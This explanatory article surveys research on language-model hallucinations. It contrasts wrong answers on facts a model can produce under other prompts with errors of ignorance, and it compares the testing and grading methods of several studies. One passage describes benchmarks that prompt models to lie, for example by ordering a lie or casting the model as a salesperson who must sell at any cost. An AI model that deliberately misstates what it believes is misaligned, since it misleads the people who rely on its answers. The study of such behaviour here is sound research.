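# Hallucination in language models despite correct internal knowledge, and how it differs from errors of ignorance

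## What does it mean for a language model to get a known fact wrong?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucinations. Many hallucinations are errors of ignorance, meaning the model never learned the fact. Others concern facts that the model gets right when asked in a different way.

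*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. When asked for Greenland's national animal with a neutral prompt, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "Polar bear" in all six attempts. When the researchers asked again with an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

A year later, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, printed the full prompt: the instruction, one worked example (who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*) and the Greenland question. The neutral prompt had three worked examples and no instruction. Because the prompts differed in both the instruction and the number of examples, the case does not show that a call for accuracy caused the error. It does show that the model could produce "Polar bear" with one prompt and failed to with the other. Two other models also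 gave wrong answers that were close to the right ones. One placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean, and the other answered "pentagon" instead of "pentahedron", a solid with five faces.

By contrast, wrong answers about a little-known person may come from ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model trained without the date can only guess. These answers look like guesses, though three attempts with one wording don't prove that the date is missing from the model.

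The fox and birthday errors look the same to a user, who sees a confident wrong answer in both cases. Simhi and colleagues argue that they need different treatment. A model that lacks a fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer, but a model that has stored the fact may answer correctly if given a better prompt or if someone intervenes in its computation.

### How a model produces an answer

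A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, describe the steps for Llama2-7B-chat, an older Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

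$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the hidden state, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_i^l$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

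Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the choice of method matters. The correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which can begin with "Saint" (probability 0.244), "St" (0.115) or "C" (0.131). Together these openings hold about half of the probability, so sampling would start a correct answer about half the time. But greedy decoding would start a wrong one, because the single most probable token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) concludes more generally that a wrong greedy answer doesn't necessarily mean the fact is absent, since the correct answer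 may be an improbable one that sampling produces only occasionally.

A language model computes its answers using numbers called weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the model answers. Information stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt. Researchers study it with closed-book question answering, in which the model has no search engine or documents and must answer from its weights. They often use TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions from real Google searches.

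Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. The Llama model in the Greenland case was a base model, so it had not been trained to follow instructions such as the demand for truthfulness. Many recent models also generate text to work on a question before they give a final answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this thinking, whether the user requests the reasoning in the prompt or the model produces it by design.

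Jiang and colleagues write each fact as a factual triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Isaac Barrow, field of profession, mathematics). This lets them query the model about the same triplet in several wordings, called matched queries. Their model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information", although the prompt contained no such information. Calderon and colleagues take facts from Wikipedia articles, where the link between two names may be too complicated for a triplet. They therefore treat each fact as a proposition about a pair of entities, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig.

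### Two kinds of error and their many names

A known-fact hallucination is a wrong answer to a factual question that the same model answers correctly under some other test. An error of ignorance is a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under none of the tests applied. Both definitions mention tests because nobody can look up a fact directly in a model's weights, so saying that a model "knew" a fact means that it passed a test. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of models that answer a question and then fail on its paraphrase, describes directly determining whether a model "knows" a fact as inherently difficult.

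One correct answer is enough to rule out ignorance as the cause of a model's errors on a question. Ignorance is harder to establish, because a model that has answered wrong many times might still answer correctly if the question is reworded. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore treat their count of ignorance-driven errors as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach.

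Research groups have drawn the line in different places and given the two sides different names.

| Research group | Error on a known fact | Error of ignorance | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | known fact hallucination | no label | Matched queries for one triplet draw both correct and incorrect outputs |
| Simhi and colleagues | HK+ | HK− | HK+: six correct answers out of six under a neutral prompt, then a wrong one under an altered prompt. HK−: no correct answer in six |
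| Kim and colleagues | semantic illusion | confabulation | Semantic illusion: some rewording, instruction or decoding setting yields the correct answer. Confabulation: none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty |
| Calderon and colleagues | recall failure | encoding failure | Recall failure: the model completes the fact in its original context but cannot reliably answer questions about it, even with thinking. Encoding failure: it can do neither |
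| Yeom and colleagues | commitment failure | no label | The answer is wrong although the first tokens of the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 |

Simhi and colleagues set the strictest standard for knowledge. They give neither of their labels to a question that the model answers correctly in two of six runs, while Kim and colleagues require only one correct answer. Few questions go unlabelled. For Llama-3.1-8B, they made up 3.4 percent of TriviaQA and 4.8 percent of Natural Questions. Simhi and colleagues assign HK−, their label for ignorance, from six runs of a single wording, so some HK− questions would become semantic illusions if rephrased. They saw a small effect of this kind when they added one more instruction to the prompt. The models then answered between 0.8 and 3.2 percent of the HK− questions correctly, which the team attributed to mislabelling.

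Calderon and colleagues label facts, while the other groups label answers or questions. They count a fact as known only if the model does well on all four of their questions about it, two of which are reversed to ask for the subject. A model can therefore answer three of the four and still have a recall failure. When they test whether a fact is stored, they also give the model the roughly hundred words of Wikipedia that lead up to it. Kim and colleagues allow no added context, so they would count some of these recall failures as confabulations.

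Commitment failure differs from the others because Yeom and colleagues identify it without asking the model a second question. They examine the probabilities the model assigned when it gave the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, but the probability of "Adam" still counts towards the correct answer. A commitment failure therefore does not guarantee that the model would ever have given the correct answer.

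The term with the most confusing conflict in meaning is "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion, because changing the seed is enough to recover the right answer. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. Anyone comparing results on "confabulations" needs to check first which meaning each paper uses.

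*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower term, CHOKE ("certain hallucinations overriding known evidence"), for known-fact hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty.

### The Moses illusion

Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" reply "two", although they know that it was Noah who had the ark. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described the effect in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that their participants gave the "Moses" answer to 52.3 percent of such questions despite having the relevant knowledge and being warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Names closer in meaning to Noah produced the illusion more readily, and it disappeared when the name was "Nixon".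 Even when Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an option on every question, people chose the "Moses" answer about half the time, and paying them for correct answers reduced the rate only slightly.

The human and language-model errors are alike mainly in their outward pattern, a wrong response when the correct fact is known. The Moses question contains an error and should be rejected, whereas the Greenland question is sound and has an answer. People who say "two" have recalled a true detail of the story but missed a wrong name, while the answer "Arctic fox" is simply false. Psychologists often explain the human error by partial matching, the idea that readers compare only some of a question's terms with memory and stop once the fit is good enough. Borrowing the human error's name for the model's error is not evidence that anything similar happens in a model's layers.

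Questions with a false premise are the closer counterpart, and researchers have tested models on them too. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Vicuna in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, though Snoopy is a dog. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) varies the grammar and plausibility of such premises. Accepting a false premise is a different error from getting a fact wrong when the question is sound.

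### What does not count as a known-fact hallucination

Contradicting a supplied document is a different failure from getting a known fact wrong. Kim and colleagues note that in early research on text generation, "hallucination" meant output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary with the wrong date in it. In such cases the correct information is in the model's input, so what the weights contain hardly matters. In an even simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered two or three in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question. Closed-book question answering excludes this kind of error because there is no document to contradict.

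Errors that come from a falsehood learned in training are harder to classify. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, a model may repeat it too, however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues set such errors aside as a distinct mechanism, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* excludes cases where the model takes an incorrect answer to be the true one. But behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that learned nothing from one that learned something false, because neither ever gives the correct answer. Both are counted as ignorant, so HK− and confabulation are mixed categories, and "ignorance" is not quite accurate for some of the errors they contain. The distinction is even less clear if the training text held both the fact and the myth, since a model might then give either one, depending on the wording.

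*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Its procedure resembles a test for known-fact hallucinations. The researchers first give the model a prompt that supplies a reason to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and take a consistent answer as the model's belief. A test for known-fact hallucinations supplies no reason to misstate the fact; the Greenland prompt, for example, did not reward naming a fox. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction, using system prompts that either order a lie or assign a role, such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost.

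Even so, Ren and colleagues infer the model's aim. They build a motive into the scenario and assume it is present, without checking each case for intent. The terminology can also confuse readers, because *HACK* calls known-fact hallucinations "dishonest". It means only that the answer does not match the model's internal knowledge, without implying a wish to deceive.

A model that says "I don't know" has not given a wrong answer, so its reply falls outside the definitions above. Kim and colleagues insist on this distinction because an admission of ignorance warns the reader, unlike a confident error. Jiang and colleagues count uncertain and irrelevant replies as errors, which is why Isaac Barrow is one of their examples. In a sample of roughly 200 of their cases, only a little over half named a wrong entity. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, because Kim and colleagues label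 questions and look for a correct answer first. Under their formal rule, a question that draws "not clear" in one wording and "mathematics" in another would still be a semantic illusion.

Inviting a model to say "I don't know" mainly changes how it responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures of two mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions they had not answered correctly. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 percent of the failures were confabulations, 2 percent were expressions of uncertainty, and 62 percent were semantic illusions. When an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 percent, while semantic illusions changed little, at 64 percent.

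## How do researchers test whether a model knew the answer?

Researchers began asking language models for the same fact in several wordings years before ChatGPT. The models of that time, such as Google's BERT, filled in a blank within a sentence instead of continuing a text. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a benchmark of factual triplets with one fill-in-the-blank sentence for each relation. They counted a fact as known if the model's most probable word for the blank was the correct object.

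Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that testing a model with a single prompt gives only a lower bound on its knowledge, because the model may have learned the fact from text with a different phrasing. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but completed "DirectX is created by" with the correct answer, Microsoft. The team generated alternative prompts automatically by searching Wikipedia for phrases that link a subject to its object, and by translating existing prompts into German and back. For BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, using the best single prompt for each relation raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1 to 34.1 percent. Combining predictions from several prompts raised it to 39.6 percent, with no change to the model.

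Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a larger and cleaner set of paraphrases called ParaRel. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. The team started with LAMA's sentences, added the correct paraphrases from the 2019 collection, searched Wikipedia for more and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students judged pairs of filled-in patterns, accepting 95.5 percent of the intended paraphrases and recognising 98.3 percent of the control pairs as different in meaning.

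ParaRel measures whether a model gives the same answer however a question is worded. A relation with $n$ patterns, or wordings, yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs for each fact, and the consistency score is the share of pairs on which the two answers match. Matching answers count as consistent even if they are wrong, as when BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in response to three different wordings. The score covers only relations with a single correct object, because two different answers about which country borders Greece can both be right. A revised version of ParaRel in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) kept that restriction.

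Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by limiting the models' choices to objects that occur in the data for each relation. Even so, the most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers on only 61.1 percent of pairs. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but gave the Dutch statesman's birthplace as Madagascar in a second wording and Luxembourg in a third.

The same experiment shows how much measured knowledge depends on the counting rule. BERT-large got 48.1 percent of the facts right with LAMA's original sentences. The figure rose to 65.7 percent when a correct answer to any wording was enough, and fell to 29.5 percent when the model had to answer every wording correctly. When no wording produced the right answer, Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had not stored the fact, since it had had several chances to produce it.

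*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* later gave these regions formal definitions. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), $Q_k$ is the set of questions that ask for a fact $k$, $A_k$ is the set of its correct answers, and $\epsilon$ is a probability threshold above 0.5:

$$K^A = \{k : P(a \mid q) > \epsilon \ \text{ for all } q \in Q_k,\ a \in A_k\}$$

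$$K^U = \{k : P(a \mid q) < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } q \in Q_k,\ a \in A_k\}$$

The model produces prompt-agnostic knowledge ($K^A$) in every wording of the prompt and unanswerable knowledge ($K^U$) in none. Everything else is prompt-sensitive knowledge. If an answer counts as produced when the model ranks it first, rather than when its probability passes a threshold, BERT-large's results on ParaRel are about 30 percent prompt-agnostic, 36 percent prompt-sensitive and 34 percent unanswerable. Known-fact hallucinations that a change of wording exposes come from the prompt-sensitive group.

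### Matched queries

Jiang and colleagues (2024), who gave the Isaac Barrow example, used paraphrases to collect errors on known facts. (Their lead author is not the Jiang of the 2019 paper.) They took triplets from CounterFact, an existing dataset built for experiments on editing facts inside a model. For each relation they wrote templates by hand, usually four and sometimes three, and filled in the subjects. This produced more than 30,000 prompts, each ending just before the object.

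A template works only if the object is the only sensible continuation. Many phrases other than an athlete's position could follow "plays as", for instance, so the team replaced it with "plays in the position of" or put the question "Which position does he play?" in front. Some ambiguity remained. To ask which network first broadcast a programme, they used templates such as "was released on" and "debuted on". A model can naturally continue either one with a date, but the scoring counts that as incorrect.

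The team then ran all the prompts through Llama2-7B-chat with greedy decoding and no worked examples. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so any difference between two outputs for the same triplet must come from the wording of the prompts. The team counted an output as correct if the object appeared within the first ten tokens. They then removed outputs that contained negations or looked like multiple-choice lists from the correct outputs, since a reply can contain the right name without asserting it.

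If a triplet produced both correct and incorrect outputs, the team could pair one prompt and its correct output with another prompt and its incorrect output. In the Isaac Barrow pair, the model completed the statement about his expertise with "mathematics" but answered the question about his field with "not clear". Both prompts in a pair concern the same fact, so when the researchers compare what happens inside the model in the two runs, they can set aside the possibility that it never learned the fact.

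The wording also changes between prompts, though, which can affect the answer. The successful Barrow prompt ends in "is in the field of", and almost any fluent continuation of that names a field. The unsuccessful one ends in "It is", which can be fluently continued with "not clear". Some of the difference between the runs may therefore reflect which phrases fit the prompt rather than whether the model recalled the fact.

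As the Barrow case shows, the team's incorrect outputs include non-answers. Of the 204 they sorted by hand, 57 gave irrelevant information and 38 expressed uncertainty, so a researcher interested only in confident false statements would have to discard nearly half. Researchers also can't use the method to study ignorance. If the model fails on every template for a triplet, the triplet is excluded from the comparison because it has no correct output to pair with the incorrect ones.

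### Repeated sampling under a neutral prompt

Simhi and colleagues instead kept the wording of each question fixed and asked it several times. They drew 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, keeping only those with answers of at most five tokens, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The neutral prompt consists of three solved questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", followed by the question being tested. A base model has to see these examples of the format before it will answer briefly. The model answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Each answer stops after five tokens and counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

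The researchers count a model as knowing the answer to a question if it gives six correct answers, and as ignorant of it (HK−) if it gives none. They set the remaining questions aside. By this rule, Llama-3.1-8B knew the answers to 15,829 TriviaQA questions and did not know the answers to 7,356. On Natural Questions, it knew 7,038 and did not know 14,739.

In the second stage, the researchers alter the prompt for only the known questions and look for HK+ errors. Simhi and colleagues kept this order in *HACK*.

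The numbers six and 0.5 are somewhat arbitrary, so the team checked whether other choices changed the labels. They labelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions under eight configurations, which varied the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the solved questions in the prompt. On average, two configurations agreed on 92 to 94 percent of the labels, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, at about 80 percent, when the prompt had no solved questions.

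These figures show that the labels are repeatable, but the labels could still be wrong. None of the eight configurations reworded the question, so they would miss a fact that the model produces only when the question is worded differently. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and the researchers suggest more flexible matching as an improvement.

They adapted their procedure from a more thorough one by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. That team gave Google's PaLM 2-S ten prompts for each question, each with a different set of four solved questions. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from every prompt, or 170 answers per question, and then sorted the questions into four categories.

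| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
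| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The two middle categories hold 40 percent of the questions, compared with about 5 percent for Simhi and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. But some of the gap probably comes from the number of prompts, since a model given ten prompts has more chances to get some right and others wrong. The small share of middle cases in the six-answer test is therefore weak evidence that models either know a fact firmly or lack it completely.

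Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about what a model knows, so they checked their Unknown category indirectly. They trained the model further on other questions and then tested it on the Unknown ones. It answered at most 3.2 percent of them correctly, which suggests that it didn't know most of those facts. When they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the category, the trained model answered a larger share of the "Unknown" questions correctly, so more facts that it could recall had been mislabeled. The six-answer test uses only one prompt per question, so its ignorance label probably has the same weakness.

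*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses ten answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. It treats a question as known if at least seven answers are correct and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. A question the model answers correctly three times out of ten therefore counts as unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues don't label a question Unknown if the model gives even one correct answer.

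### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues start with a question the model answered incorrectly and look for any way of asking it that produces a correct answer. For a fixed model and question $Q$, they call the original prompt $c_0$ and define $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ as a finite set of other test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting, without adding hints. The response $r(c)$ to any condition $c$ is a correct answer, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed incorrect answer.

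If the response to $c_0$ is correct, the question gets the label NH (no hallucination). Otherwise it gets exactly one of three labels, where $c$ ranges over the original prompt and all the conditions in $\mathcal{V}(Q)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 1 \\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 1 \\
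\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

An error counts as a semantic illusion if at least one of the model's responses to the question is correct. If no response is correct but at least one admits uncertainty, the question gets the uncertainty label. If every response commits to a wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

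The team applied these definitions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They generated 30 paraphrases of each question with AI tools and checked them for changed meanings and hints. They used three instructions that ask only for an answer, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." They also used five decoding settings, which were greedy decoding and four combinations of a lower or higher temperature with a narrower or wider choice of tokens. Combining every paraphrase, instruction and decoding setting gives 450 conditions per question. A second version of the test adds the instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know", for a total of 600.

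Few researchers could run hundreds of conditions per question, so the team tested how many paraphrases are necessary. They drew smaller sets from the pool of 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. With about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement levelled off similarly for three other models, Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B.

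Decoding settings changed the labels less than they changed the text. Llama's responses were identical across settings only 34 percent of the time, but their labels agreed 85 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding as a practical default. They also ask researchers to publish the curve showing how the labels settle on their own data.

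The figure of ten should be interpreted with caution, because few paraphrases of a typical semantic-illusion question drew a correct answer. When the team used all 30 paraphrases, the median share answered correctly was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four paraphrases per question.

A test with few paraphrases can mistake a known fact for an unknown one. If each paraphrase independently has a 13 percent chance of drawing the correct answer, the probability that ten paraphrases all fail is $0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$, so about a quarter of such facts would look like ignorance. With 30 paraphrases, the probability drops to $0.87^{30} \approx 0.015$. But if only 2 percent of wordings can recover a fact, even 30 paraphrases will all fail more often than not ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Real paraphrases resemble one another, so their failures tend to coincide, and the true risk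 of missing a known fact is probably higher.

Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge because adding a condition can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, since a correct answer that the model has already given still counts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, that any set of prompts gives a lower bound on what a model knows. It therefore also gives an upper bound on what the model lacks. Agreement with the pool of 30 shows that the labels have settled for that pool, but a thirty-first wording could still produce a correct answer. Both bounds also assume that a correct answer reflects knowledge and not a lucky guess.

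A paraphrase could also cheat by giving the answer away. If the reworded question contains an extra clue, a correct response no longer shows that the original question was within the model's reach. To check for this, the team measured how much each paraphrase $V$ changed the log-probability of the correct answer $A$ compared with the original question $Q$:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

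A paraphrase that leaked information should give a clearly positive value, but the values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. If leaks explained the semantic illusions, their paraphrases should have been more revealing than those of the confabulations, and they weren't. A few paraphrases could still have leaked information, however, and a single correct answer is enough to change a label.

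Researchers have seldom run such tests before concluding that a model needs outside information. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They followed up the papers that defined hallucination as a factual error and engaged with uncertainty. Of the 91 papers, 15 percent were in this group and concluded that external knowledge was necessary. Most of these, 11 percent of the 91, had never checked whether the errors disappeared under a different wording, instruction or decoding setting.

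### One fact under three rules

An invented example shows how the three procedures can disagree. Suppose that a novelist named Clara Venn was born in Ghent, and that a model gives the following answers. The first four prompts use the birthplace templates of Jiang and colleagues.

| No. | Prompt | Decoding | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Clara Venn was born in the city of" | Greedy | Ghent |
| 2 | "Clara Venn is originally from the city of" | Greedy | Antwerp |
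| 3 | "Clara Venn is native to the city of" | Greedy | Antwerp |
| 4 | "Which city was Clara Venn born in? Clara Venn was born in" | Greedy | a family of musicians |
| 5 | Three solved questions, then "Where was Clara Venn born?" | Greedy | Antwerp |
| 6–10 | Same as 5 | Temperature 0.5 | Antwerp, five times |

The matched-query rule uses answers 1 to 4, and the neutral-prompt rule uses answers 5 to 10. For the re-elicitation rule, prompt 5 is the original prompt and all the others are test conditions. This assumes that solved questions about other topics add no hints. The next table gives the labels for this list and for some slightly changed versions of it.

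| Answers | Matched queries | Neutral prompt | Re-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | Known fact hallucination | HK− (ignorance) | Semantic illusion |
| One of answers 6–10 becomes Ghent | Known fact hallucination | No label | Semantic illusion |
| Answer 1 becomes Antwerp | No label | HK− (ignorance) | Confabulation |
| Answer 1 becomes Antwerp and answer 4 becomes "I don't know" | No label | HK− (ignorance) | Expressed uncertainty |
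| Answers 5–10 all become Ghent | Known fact hallucination | Known; HK+ if an altered prompt then draws a wrong answer | No hallucination |

Given these answers, two of the procedures classify the model as having the fact, but the neutral-prompt rule does not because it excludes answer 1. If answer 1 were Antwerp, all three procedures would agree, but there would be no evidence that the model could ever have named Ghent. Answer 4, which mentions a musical family, counts as incorrect in the matched-query method even though it names no city. Replacing it with "I don't know" would not change the result of that method, but under re-elicitation it could change the classification from confabulation to expressed uncertainty.

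The last row arises because Simhi and colleagues start with questions the model answers correctly and try to make it fail, whereas Kim and colleagues start with failures and try to make it succeed. The same pair of answers can therefore receive different labels depending on which prompt counts as the original. In the Greenland case, the model was right under the neutral prompt and wrong under the demand for accuracy, which Simhi and colleagues record as an HK+ error. Under the re-elicitation rule, the case is a semantic illusion if the demand for accuracy is the original prompt. If the neutral prompt is the original, there is no hallucination to label.

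## Does a correct answer elsewhere prove knowledge?

A correct answer rules out ignorance only if the model did not guess it. Suppose a model has never learned a fact but has a 5 percent chance of naming the right answer on each try. In ten independent tries, it gets at least one right with probability $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. In 30 tries, the probability is about 0.79. A test that accepts any correct answer as proof of knowledge would therefore credit the model with many facts it never learned, and more tries would increase that number.

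Kim and colleagues use a test of this kind, so their semantic illusions could include lucky guesses. If a model guessed correctly 5 percent of the time, its median among questions with at least one correct answer would be about two correct in 30 paraphrases, or 0.07. The observed medians were 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, so guessing at that rate does not easily explain the typical case. But half of the questions lie at or below the observed medians, and a model with no knowledge would match Llama's median if it guessed correctly 13 percent of the time.

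Whether such a rate is plausible depends on the question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sorted 24 kinds of factual question by how easy they are to guess. There are only about 200 capital cities but billions of possible spouses, and a model asked for someone's profession can do fairly well by naming a common one. The paper rated only five of the 24 kinds as both hard to guess and precise enough to have a single answer. It rated an athlete's position, which Jiang and colleagues used in their matched queries, as easy to guess. The best reply to the guessing objection is therefore to weigh each correct answer by how unlikely a guess was to produce it. Correctly naming an obscure person's spouse once is better evidence of knowledge than correctly saying several times that a footballer plays in midfield.

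Researchers could also measure the guessing rate with questions whose answers a model cannot have stored. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a benchmark of 3,000 questions, some of them about events after the models' training data ended. It measures whether models admit the limits of their knowledge, but correct answers to those about later events would also show how often a model guesses correctly.

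The six-out-of-six rule of Simhi and colleagues makes lucky passes very rare, but it still admits questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time passes with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. When the researchers then alter the prompt, the model has a 10 percent chance of failing even if the alteration makes no difference. Some HK+ errors are therefore due to chance and not to the altered prompt. However, chance alone would not explain why errors became more common when Simhi and colleagues put false answers into the prompt. A cleaner check would be to repeat the neutral prompt with new worked examples and subtract the errors that still occur from the HK+ count.

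Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, but real tries are not. A model that lacks a fact may repeat the same wrong guess, so ten tries could produce a lucky hit less than 40 percent of the time. In the six-answer test, all six runs share one prompt. If that prompt happens to suit the question, the runs will tend to succeed together, and shaky facts will pass more than 53 percent of the time.

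### Errors in wording and grading

A paraphrase can add a hint that the original question lacked. One of the questions in *Inside-Out* is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Rewording the question as "Which company makes the Volvo B58 bus?" helps to rule out the engine. If a model then switched its answer from BMW to Volvo, a researcher would record a recovered fact even though the new wording had helped the model. Kim and colleagues report that their paraphrases did not, on average, make the correct answer more probable. That is good evidence against widespread leaks, but individual paraphrases could still contain hints.

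Other questions have more than one true answer. The reference answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County, so a grader would reject "Minnesota", which is also true. A model that gave the state in response to one wording and the county in response to another would appear to have made an error and then recovered the fact.

Automatic grading adds errors. *Inside-Out* graded answers with another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, which followed fixed steps to decide whether each answer meant the same thing as the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it marked essentially all of the correct answers as correct. Exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the reference, accepted only 19 to 40 percent of them, depending on the type of question.

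The looser matching that Simhi and colleagues use, which looks for the reference answer anywhere in the output, can also mark a correct answer wrong. Their reference answer for the number of pipers in "The Twelve Days of Christmas" is "Eleven", so the search would miss "11". If a model wrote "Eleven" under the neutral prompt and "11" under an altered one, the study would record a known-fact hallucination even though both answers were correct.

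The re-elicitation test is especially vulnerable to a judge that accepts wrong answers, because a single accepted answer is enough to label a fact as known. On questions about manufacturers, the Qwen judge wrongly accepted about 0.24 percent of all the answers it graded. Over 30 independent answers, that rate gives roughly a 7 percent chance of at least one false acceptance. Requiring two or three correct answers before calling a fact known would protect against both grading errors and lucky guesses, but it would miss some facts that the model can produce only rarely.

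### Facts a model can recognise but not state

Tests that count only stated answers will miss any fact that a model has stored but does not produce. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. To look for it, they collected many candidate answers to each question and checked whether scores computed from the model ranked the correct ones above the wrong ones. (The lead author also led the 2024 study that sampled 170 answers per question.)

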